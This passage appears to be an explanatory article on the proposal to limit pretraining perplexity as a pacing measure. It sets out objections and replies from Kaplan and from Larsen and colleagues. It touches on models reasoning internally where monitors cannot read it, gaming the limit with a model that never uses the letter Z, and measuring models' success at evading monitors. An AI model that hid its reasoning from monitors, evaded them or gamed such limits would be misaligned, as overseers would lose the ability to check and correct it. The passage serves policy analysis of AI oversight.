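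The third objection is that a cap could make AI more dangerous by pushing developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where rewards can be faulty. The audit scores are Kaplan's main evidence that stronger pretraining is safer. But OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan replies that monitor models will improve too, and judges that unrestricted reinforcement learning is the greater risk. Anthropic and OpenAI compete, so each has some reason to prefer a limit that suits its own methods, but the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 uses OpenAI's own loss figures.

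The AI Futures Project wants AI development to slow down, but thinks limiting pre-training perplexity is one of the weaker ways to do it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how the limit could be gamed. A model that never uses the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn them into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit.

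Larsen and colleagues' other main worry is overhang, the progress that builds up unused while a limit is in force. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year during a six-month cap, developers would end it with methods about 2.4 times as efficient, which they could use at once. A rival could also steal those methods during the cap. They would therefore limit research on pretraining algorithms too. They still support the cap as it stands, provided that a reasonable third party enforces it, because a delay is worth having unless the later catch-up takes away more time than the cap gained.

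Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements made after all training is finished. According to 机器之心, these include broad ability, success at evading monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This combination would have caught o3, but the warning would come later, because developers can run those tests only once the more capable model exists.
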